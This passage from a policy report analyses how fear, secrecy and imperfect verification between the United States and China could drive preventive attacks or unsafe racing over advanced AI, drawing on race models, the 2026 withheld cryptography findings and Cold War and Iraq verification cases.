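Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance of the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. Delaney's figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would sabotage American AI and the United States would not give way, though he does not calculate this himself. This outcome is about two-thirds as likely as the hoped-for one. It need not mean war, since even successful cyberattacks count as delay, but it is what the RAND critics fear. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and he warns that the claims affect each other. If China expected the United States to fight, it would be less likely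 to act at all.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that the probability of preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms. They built a framework of variables that make governments more or less likely to start a preventive war, and applied it to three AGI scenarios. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. Both conclusions remain in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

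One explanation for the second finding is that the state without AGI, though it has more to fear, would be attacking a stronger opponent. A state that already had AGI might expect smaller losses and a better chance of success. If AGI cut *K* from 30 to 15 with *s* at 0.9, the fear threshold for an attack would fall from 33 to 17 per cent. This fits the earlier point that a leading state has a reason to use an advantage that will soon disappear.

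The case for attack depends heavily on whether leaders believe AGI brings dominance. Suppose a government thinks a rival that gained dominance would be 40 per cent likely to abuse it. If the government is certain that AGI brings dominance, *q* is 40 per cent, enough to justify attack when the threshold is 33 per cent. If it thinks the chance of dominance is only 50 per cent, *q* is 20 per cent and it should wait. The newsletter Import AI answered the question of whether advanced AI makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It added that researchers may raise the risk of attack by explaining AI's potential to officials, but would leave them unprepared by keeping quiet.

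RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes policy exercises in which participants considered how Washington should respond if China reached AGI first. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage gave more serious thought to measures that would help American AI but might undermine stability in a crisis. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage was real. In Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Fearon similarly writes that preventive and preemptive conflict over AGI should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers share his doubts about what it can do.

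American analysts have begun to discuss preventive action openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the US government rehearse the decision to halt a Chinese AGI project, including what would justify intervention and how to carry it out. The news site Futurism put the proposal more starkly in a headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). The CNAS report also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and might not arrive at an identifiable moment, both of which weaken the case for an attack.

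Jacob Stokes, who wrote a think tank report that discussed attacking China's data centres, said at an online event that American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such an attack. The overseas Chinese news site 华侨网 treated the report as a threat. It said in September 2026 that the report was not government policy but that publishing such an idea would poison the atmosphere. It quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who called it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future. A Chinese official reading this could not tell whether the United States was taking a precaution or planning an attack, and would have a reason to hide or disperse the data centres. American agencies would then know less about what those centres were for, and might fear them more.

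## Secrecy as a response to distrust and a cause of it

Fear of sabotage is one of several reasons to hide AI work, and all of them apply to peaceful governments as well as hostile ones.

Theft is the most familiar reason for secrecy. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the product of an enormous project for almost nothing, and the copying that American agencies alleged in September 2026 required only the models' answers. The risk of sabotage gives governments a reason to hide where the work happens as well as what it produces. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller lists hiding AGI facilities as one way to make an attack look unlikely to succeed.

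The leading state may also want to hide how far ahead it is, because merely demonstrating that something is possible can intensify competition, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). A state with weak defences has a different reason for secrecy. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad arms limits would have required because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019).

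Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, so secrecy that began as a precaution can feed the distrust behind it.

1. A state fears theft or sabotage and restricts what outsiders can see.
2. Its rival loses evidence that might have been reassuring, such as test results or the true size of a lead.
3. The rival fills the gap with guesses and, if it reasons from the worst case, with alarming ones.
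4. It spies harder to find out.
5. The first state catches some of the spies, concludes that it was right to be secretive, and tightens its rules.

Secrecy can do more harm by removing reassurance than by arousing suspicion. In an invented example, a government sees a 20 per cent chance that a foreign project has a hostile purpose. It thinks hostile projects stay secret 95 per cent of the time and peaceful ones 70 per cent, because peaceful laboratories also fear thieves. Finding the project secret should raise the government's estimate only to about 25 per cent, but finding it open would have lowered the estimate to 4 per cent.

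If only 30 per cent of peaceful projects were secret, secrecy would raise the estimate to 44 per cent. A government that knows how much it spies therefore has less reason to be alarmed when its rival keeps its work secret, though it may not judge the rival so fairly. The online essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that ambiguity one culture considers acceptable can look like deception to another.

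The cycle of secrecy and distrust also affects people inside each country. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to hinder joint American and Chinese safety research and to promote secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the dangers. With more secrecy, outside experts would also have less chance to notice faults in a system.

### Why inspection can make a state less safe

Letting inspectors in would seem to break the cycle of secrecy and distrust. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely do so, given how much they spend on arms that an agreement could limit. They consider it incomplete to answer, as is usual, that each state fears the other would cheat in secret, because a state can admit inspectors. If inspectors could detect cheating immediately, neither side would need to trust the other, and it would not matter whether either had aggressive aims.

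The obstacle, according to Coe and Vaynman, is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is keeping its word. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack the base. Monitoring must be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*.

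Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each round, a secret effort costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it has not yet succeeded, monitors catch it with probability *τ*. Let *G* be the gain from success compared with being caught and punished, and *S* the largest reward for good behaviour that the watching state can afford to offer. Leaving out the discounting of future rewards, an agreement can deter cheating if

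[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

With *S* at 20, *G* at 60 and *k* at 1, a state with a 10 per cent chance of success per round needs monitoring that catches at least 17 per cent of attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, monitors must catch 44 per cent. If monitoring that catches more than 30 per cent would reveal enough to make an attack on the inspected state attractive, an agreement is possible when the chance of success is 10 per cent but not when it is 20 per cent. AI that speeds up weapons research, or its own development, could raise the chance of success by that much.

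Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq did this because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Because of the obstruction, other governments could not confirm that the programmes had ended.

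In the model, some agreement would always be possible if inspection revealed nothing of military value beyond compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. This would hold even if a state could arm quickly and its rival could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of any cheating at once and be no worse off than without the agreement. AI inspections that disclosed only compliance, such as those that return just a "pass" or "fail", would therefore be valuable even between governments that expected the worst of each other.

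Several features of AI make the trade-off severe. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce and hard to distinguish from civilian technology, and more dangerous when other secrets are kept nearby. For this reason, they consider cyber weapons harder to limit than warships. A country has less to lose from inspections if civilian firms own the relevant sites and the press already reports on them. By that measure, American laboratories should be easier to open to inspectors than Chinese ones, though their owners would still object to exposing trade secrets.

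In the Perry World House collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce visible differences between the two, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This would make it easier for observers to tell offensive from defensive preparations, which is Jervis's second condition. But the owner of an unmarked civilian model could still use it for an attack, so the marks would reassure a rival only if civilian systems were much less dangerous than military ones.

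According to a summary by New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from political changes inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can sometimes make an arms control agreement possible. A change of government that makes an old promise less reliable might therefore also be a chance to negotiate a new one.

### Weights, training methods and security flaws

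Inspection puts some AI secrets at greater risk than others. Model weights are the most valuable thing an inspector could take. Unlike an inspector who only sees a missile, one who copies the weights gains the whole capability and can remove its safeguards. Testing the model in a sealed building might prevent copying. Some Chinese laboratories already publish their models' weights, so inspecting those models would expose little more.

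Training methods are harder to protect because an inspector can memorise an important idea. An auditor who knows how a developer trained a model can better judge what might have gone wrong with its alignment, but a rival that learned the methods could use them to catch up. A leading state that valued its advantage would have to decide whether reassuring others was worth losing some of it. If it mainly wanted to avoid frightening them, it might welcome both the reassurance and the smaller lead.

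*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which a leader shares some technical discoveries and a laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. In some circumstances, both sides would keep to the bargain out of self-interest. With AI, the leader might share medical models or safety techniques if the laggard agreed not to build systems that carry out cyberattacks. The leader would still have to judge whether the shared knowledge would help the laggard build those systems.

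Security flaws are especially hard to disclose safely. Suppose an American laboratory's AI discovers a way to break a widely used encryption method, and the laboratory wants to convince Beijing that it intends only to fix the weakness. To prove exactly what it has found, it must hand over details that Beijing could use to attack systems not yet fixed. If it withholds them, Beijing must take both the finding and the intention on trust. The same problem applies to flaws in a laboratory's own defences, because an inspector who checks whether thieves could steal a model learns how they might do it.

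### Four problems in watching a rival

Without inspections, governments depend on satellites, spies and public information. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold argues that these sources may not be good enough to support the sabotage threats that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

1. **Misleading measures.** Agencies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a new algorithm or a better way of using data. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 partly because its developers had needed far less infrastructure than their American competitors.
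2. **Speed.** A laboratory might achieve a breakthrough, and use it or lose control of it, before foreign agencies understand what has happened.
3. **Dispersal.** At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, many of them at several sites. Arnold thinks Chinese firms are harder to infiltrate, although they publish more of their models.
4. **Provocation.** Spying to measure progress looks much like spying to steal it. The target may also spread false information to seem further behind than it is, and the discovery of the lie would cause more alarm.

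Arnold distinguishes two kinds of error. In a false alarm, American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and order sabotage. In a missed warning, they might overlook a new model design that gave China a decisive lead.

Secrecy makes it harder for a state to detect a rival's breakthrough without also raising false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and an intelligence agency would detect 80 per cent of real cases. If it also raised the alarm in 10 per cent of harmless cases, about 30 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Better concealment might force the agency to rely on weaker clues. If it kept catching 80 per cent of breakthroughs by accepting false alarms in 30 per cent of harmless cases, only about 12 per cent of its alarms would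 be correct. If alarms led to sabotage, a harmless state that hid its work would have tripled its risk of being sabotaged by mistake.

Whether the government in this example should sabotage its rival depends on how much worse a missed breakthrough would be than needless sabotage. If it would be ten times as bad, and sabotage always worked, the government should sabotage the rival only if the agency raised an alarm. If it would be 100 times as bad, the government would do better to sabotage the rival even without an alarm. Neither its intelligence nor modest improvements in openness would then affect its choice.

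The seriousness of the speed problem depends on how quickly AI could improve itself, which is disputed, as described earlier. Arnold does not reject the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, but he wants governments to track more measures, including talent, energy and algorithms, and to agree on clear thresholds. Tracking some of these measures would require the kind of spying he considers provocative.

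### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 article) shows that a disaster could become more likely if better spies or greater openness gave both sides an accurate picture of who was ahead.

In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

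Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Conditions | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High enmity, skill matters less** (*e* = 1, *μ* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **High enmity, skill matters more** (*e* = 1, *μ* = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| **Lower enmity, skill matters less** (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

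Complete ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that does not know its own capability cannot tell when it is weak enough to need to take risks. Governments can't choose this ignorance for long, so the practical comparison is between the last two columns. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a disaster can happen only if a weak team wins. If both capabilities are public, even two strong teams cut corners when they are nearly level, which doubles the danger in the middle row.

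Emery-Xu and colleagues change one important assumption. In the earlier model, the highest score always wins. In theirs, a better score only improves the odds, as it might in research that depends partly on luck. If the two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. A lead of 0.5 gives the leader a 62 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 95 per cent chance when *m* is 6.

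When information is public, closely matched states are still tempted to take risks, but states that discover a wide gap compete less. When luck matters a lot, even closely matched states gain little by taking risks, and openness is safer than private knowledge. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once *m* exceeds about 6.

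It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be higher when a technology builds on an existing one and developers know what works. That fits a new version of a language model better than the invention of superintelligence by some unknown method. They also suggest that decisiveness rises as success begins to look achievable, as it did for the atomic bomb between 1939 and 1942. If AI follows that pattern, openness about capabilities would be safest early in development and most dangerous near the end.

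Both models cover only information about who is ahead. They leave out the effect of a state learning that its rival's AI is aligned or that its rival has no wish to dominate it. That knowledge would probably lower *e*, which measures how much a state minds losing. In the table's last column, halving *e* when *μ* is 1 cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent. States might therefore benefit from showing each other evidence of caution and restraint, even if publishing exact rankings of their strongest models would encourage them to rush. In practice, though, the tests that provide such evidence often also reveal how strong the models are.

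### Information that supports restraint

Knowledge of a rival's progress can have a different effect if states can respond to it. *Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 paper on AI races, notes that a race in which everyone chooses once leaves out observation and coordination over time. Information about rivals shows a state whom it has to beat, and in a continuing race it also shows when a rival has broken a promise.

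*Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers firms that keep new AI models internal for a fixed period before a rival sees them. As in the repeated RAND game, slower detection makes cheating more attractive. Even a short delay ends restraint if the risk of disaster is very low, while restraint survives any delay if the risk is high enough. At risk levels in between, restraint survives only up to a maximum delay.

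In a rough illustration using the paper's formula, developing AI at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. The firms discount future profits by 30 per cent a year, and safety research advances half as fast as AI can. Once AI gets ahead of safety, there is a constant yearly risk of disaster.

| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay at which restraint can last |
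|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 8% | About 3½ years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

If a laboratory kept its best models hidden for a year, restraint would be impossible in the second row but not in the third. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh think their paper's results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, developers could help restraint by disclosing a new model's existence early, even if they did not release it. But two states that had not agreed to hold back would have no promise to check, and disclosure might only show them how close they were. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, described earlier, players took more risks when they were behind, which is another reason for governments to be careful about what they reveal before they reach an agreement.

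### The ambiguous years before advanced AI

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps places the danger in the period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something transformative may be coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge one another, so she suggests that faster development could be safer, as long as others can observe it.

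She assumes that governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if designs and data stay private. She also expects AGI to serve partly as shared infrastructure for prediction. For example, rival governments might run separate systems but use common methods to simulate a blockade or sanctions, and so better understand how the other side would react.

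In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the main danger is an accident caused by haste, so learning that a rival is close can be harmful because it can make a state hurry. For Kreps, the main danger is a crisis caused by misjudgement, which the same knowledge can help prevent. Two governments with well-aligned AI would have less to fear from accidents and relatively more from misjudgement, which strengthens her case for openness.

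Kreps's case for speed is weaker. She acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival does not may be at a disadvantage, and that a government hoping for a temporary lead may prefer secrecy. But racing strengthens that preference, so the speed she recommends may destroy the openness her argument depends on. In the same collection, Miles Brundage objects that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that AI would do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to right, the ambiguous period will be short without any further acceleration, and governments would do better to make progress visible.

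### Restricted models and technologies in 2026

Developers and governments restricted more of their strongest AI during 2026, often to prevent misuse. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The restriction could keep criminals from using those abilities, but it also prevents ordinary Chinese users from measuring them, and officials in Beijing may wonder which American agencies are among the testers.

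In October, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft covered the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites or apps. Technology already published would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

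These rules would still let American agencies study China's published models, their most useful source of information on Chinese AI. But fewer models might be published in future if developers found it easier to keep a new one within China. An American analyst might see such a change as evidence of a hidden military project, although the US government has given similar reasons for its own controls.

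### The withheld cryptography findings

The clearest case in 2026 of secrecy and distrust reinforcing each other began with open publication. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from Anthropic, described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish the details safely. On 30 November it published further papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed partly to resist future quantum computers.

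Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies' findings posed a major threat to encryption that protects sensitive information. It urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to "post-quantum" methods. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said jointly that there was no immediate and widespread threat. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026), noted the difference in tone and reported that Reuters could not reconcile the two statements. Neither statement identified the affected systems or the companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

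On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the findings did not affect the official American post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

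Chinese journalists had only public information to work with. Hu Dingkun of the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) noticed that the American government's statements used the plurals "companies" and "discoveries". Hu concluded that more than one company had made findings, and that there were breakthroughs beyond the published papers, very probably more threatening ones. Hu also quoted Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected everything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common kinds.

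Hu's suspicion was largely correct. The joint statement, which the article does not mention, confirmed that two companies had made separate discoveries unrelated to the lattice papers. A reader in Beijing who expected American laboratories to hide important abilities therefore had good reason to expect the same in future. But the episode does not show that Chinese observers always assume hostile motives. Hu did not accuse Washington of planning an attack, and Xinhua reported the NSA's warning matter-of-factly as a call to upgrade encryption.

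The companies had a strong reason not to publish the methods, because criminals and governments could have used them to attack systems that their owners had not yet replaced. Even the two companies expected to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to the new standards. Yet the NSA, which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. Chinese officials would have to consider whether American agencies were doing the same with China's messages, and they could not learn from the statements how much was at risk.

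Withholding the findings would not necessarily preserve an American advantage. Researchers at universities in Finland and China reported on 30 November that Chinese AI models had helped them discover 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to withstand future advances in computing. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) presented this as evidence of China's ability in the field. The joint statement also acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States were doing such research. If Chinese laboratories independently found the same weaknesses and also withheld them, both governments might know about the same weaknesses while each worried that the other had something worse.

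The companies did share one useful thing, the advice to switch to post-quantum methods. Anyone can follow it without knowing how to break the older methods, and a Chinese bank that does so becomes safer from American intruders and from criminals. Washington could go further by using the new incident channel to tell Beijing which kinds of system to replace first. Beijing might still suspect that the NSA knew of a flaw in the replacement, but its own cryptographers could examine the published standards, or it could choose different ones.

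## Past weapons programmes that rivals could not verify

Governments have often had to guess what a rival was hiding. In the four cases below, later evidence shows how accurate some of those guesses were, and whether a lack of verification was enough to cause fear and damaging reactions.

### Soviet air defences and American multiple warheads

In November 1964, American analysts were comparing a new missile site near Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, with installations at a Soviet test centre. They could see the launchers but did not know what the missiles were for. The title of their report, the CIA's *Comparison of Tallinn AMM/SAM Launch Complex with Elements of SSATC, USSR* (1964), allows for either an anti-missile missile (AMM) or a surface-to-air missile (SAM), which is used mainly against aircraft. The difference mattered because the United States relied on its own missiles getting through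 to deter a Soviet attack.

Similar sites soon appeared across the European part of the Soviet Union. In late 1966 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wrote in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the sites might be for defence against missiles, bombers or both, and that Soviet priorities pointed to missile defence. He recommended fitting 400 land-based missiles and the missiles of 31 submarines with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The extra warheads could overwhelm a defence.

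McNamara wanted to guard against a "worst case" in which the Soviet Union had both accurate MIRVs and a very large missile defence, which he illustrated with more than 4,200 reliable interceptors by 1972. He called this combination unlikely. He dismissed even more extreme threats as too improbable to justify further measures, so he was not reasoning purely from the worst case.

By late 1967, the US intelligence agencies had judged in *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* that the Tallinn system was meant to defend against aircraft and the missiles they launch from a distance. Its sites stood in lines across likely bomber routes and around important targets. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the evidence did not justify that much confidence, and the intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force added their own statements.

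The majority was right. Raymond Garthoff explains in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the missile's high-altitude reach misled some analysts. That reach seemed pointless against American bombers, given how they planned to attack, so these analysts inferred that the missile's real targets were other missiles. The Soviet Union did build a missile defence around Moscow, but according to a Soviet document translated by the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), the version in service from 1979 could stop a single ballistic missile from some directions.

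Engineers were widely discussing MIRVs by 1962, and the Pentagon decided to develop them in the autumn of 1964, when analysts were still puzzling over the first Tallinn sites. These dates do not fit the explanation that the United States built MIRVs because it mistook an air defence for a missile defence. *The Origin of MIRV* quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, who told the Senate that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets in the Soviet Union than they had missiles to hit them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird also denied in 1969 that MIRVs were a response to the Moscow system. In a 1985 essay quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), however, he described them as "a needed hedge" against Soviet missile defence.

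Officials also had bureaucratic reasons to favour one reading of the evidence. McNamara used MIRVs to resist military demands for more missiles and for an American missile defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted that defence, and the State Department's Office of the Historian notes that they cited the ambiguous intelligence on Tallinn as proof of hostile Soviet intent.

*MIRV*, a secret weapons-laboratory history by Daniel Ruchonnet (1976), concludes that getting past defences and covering more targets would each probably have been reason enough to build MIRVs. The uncertainty about Tallinn therefore probably affected how many MIRVs the United States wanted and how urgently, but not whether it built them. The history also reports that in 1961, presidential science advisers who lacked conclusive intelligence on Soviet missile defence based their estimates on Nike-Zeus, an American system,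 so they were partly preparing to defeat a US design.

The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970 in response to a feared Soviet missile defence, even though that fear had faded. A 1969 cover note to *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study* summarises Wood's argument that the United States had already built or planned enough to overwhelm a far larger defence than its agencies then expected. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. *Diverting the Arms Race* calls the US policy self-defeating because President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had misjudged how quickly Soviet MIRVs would arrive.

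MIRVs were a hedge against a defence that hardly existed, but they also made it more tempting to strike first, which strengthened the reciprocal fear that Schelling had described. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a warhead destroys its target 80 per cent of the time. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would have to fire all 1,000 missiles to destroy 800. With three, it could destroy the same number by firing 334 and keep 666 in reserve.

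### Biological weapons after the 1972 convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect. Milton Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that a British draft had included on-site verification, which American and Soviet negotiators removed.

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. The Soviet programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that together could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

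American agencies may have encouraged this by accident. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the 1969 announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that an offensive biological programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. There were no secret American sites for Soviet intelligence to find, but Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed in the American programme until he visited its supposed sites in December 1991.

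Researchers disagree about how much this belief mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author, Raymond Zilinskas, thought Soviet officials had increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. Two years later, Leitenberg wrote that the false messages had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both claims could be true if fear of an American programme enlarged one part of a Soviet programme that already had supporters. The Soviet Union had started its programme in 1928, when no other country had one. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* mentions another possible motive, offsetting American nuclear superiority.

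Western suspicions that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, by contrast, were correct. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. An émigré newspaper in West Germany had reported on the outbreak by October, according to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* (2017). Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. After the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in 1989, American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times in little over a year. President Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed, but Russian officials later denied it again, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

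This case supports a different argument for verification, which is that inspections can expose violations. The lack of inspections may have let false fears grow in Moscow, but it certainly helped a large violation continue for nearly two decades. A government that fully trusted the treaty would have been wrong. Even so, the United States did not restart its own offensive programme or attack the Soviet one. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet delivery systems that Leitenberg describes could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska.

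### The Able Archer exercise of 1983

In 1983 the Soviet government knew roughly what weapons the United States had, but not whether American leaders meant to use them first. Two years earlier the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had told its foreign stations to look for signs of a coming nuclear attack, such as an unusual number of lit windows in government offices at night.

A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes a KGB computer model that rated Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

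Events that autumn added to the tension. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The United States was also about to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet officials feared the missiles could reach their command centres within minutes.

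In early November, NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. According to the 1990 review, the Soviet military put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert in response. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in reply, and the exercise ended without incident. Nobody has found evidence that the United States was planning to attack.

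It is still unclear how frightened Soviet leaders were. US intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that those leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The 1990 review was more alarming, and suggested that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without realising it. The historian Simon Miles, drawing on Warsaw Pact archives, argued in 2020 that Soviet and allied intelligence had recognised that the exercise was only a drill, and that the war scare is largely a myth.

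The KGB's reports are poor evidence of what its officers believed. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that his colleagues reported alarming signs they did not take seriously, because Moscow had ordered them to look for signs of an attack. The order is better evidence that some Soviet leaders were afraid, since they issued it long before the exercise.

Fear of this kind can also prompt a rival to offer reassurance. A week after the exercise, President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders seemed so worried about an attack that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one. He gave a more conciliatory speech the following January, though historians disagree about how much the war scare influenced him.

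### Iraq before the 2003 invasion

Iraq is the only one of the four cases that ended in war, and the only one with international inspectors at work at the time. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than foreign agencies had thought. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without keeping convincing records, and until 1995 it denied ever having had an offensive biological programme. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002.

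Much of the remaining uncertainty about Iraq's weapons came from its record-keeping. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council that two Iraqi accounts of how many chemical bombs Iraq had used in the 1980s differed by 6,500. Nobody outside Iraq could tell whether those bombs still existed or the records were wrong.

American agencies concluded in October 2002 that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the nuclear finding. Inspectors then made hundreds of visits without finding stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

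A government that was confident enough at the start might remain convinced after so many fruitless visits. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 95 per cent sure that weapons exist and expects inspectors to find them 60 per cent of the time if they exist. A clean result should lower its confidence only to 88 per cent. A government that started at 50 per cent would drop to 29 per cent. Iraq's earlier lies had given other governments a reason to start with high confidence.

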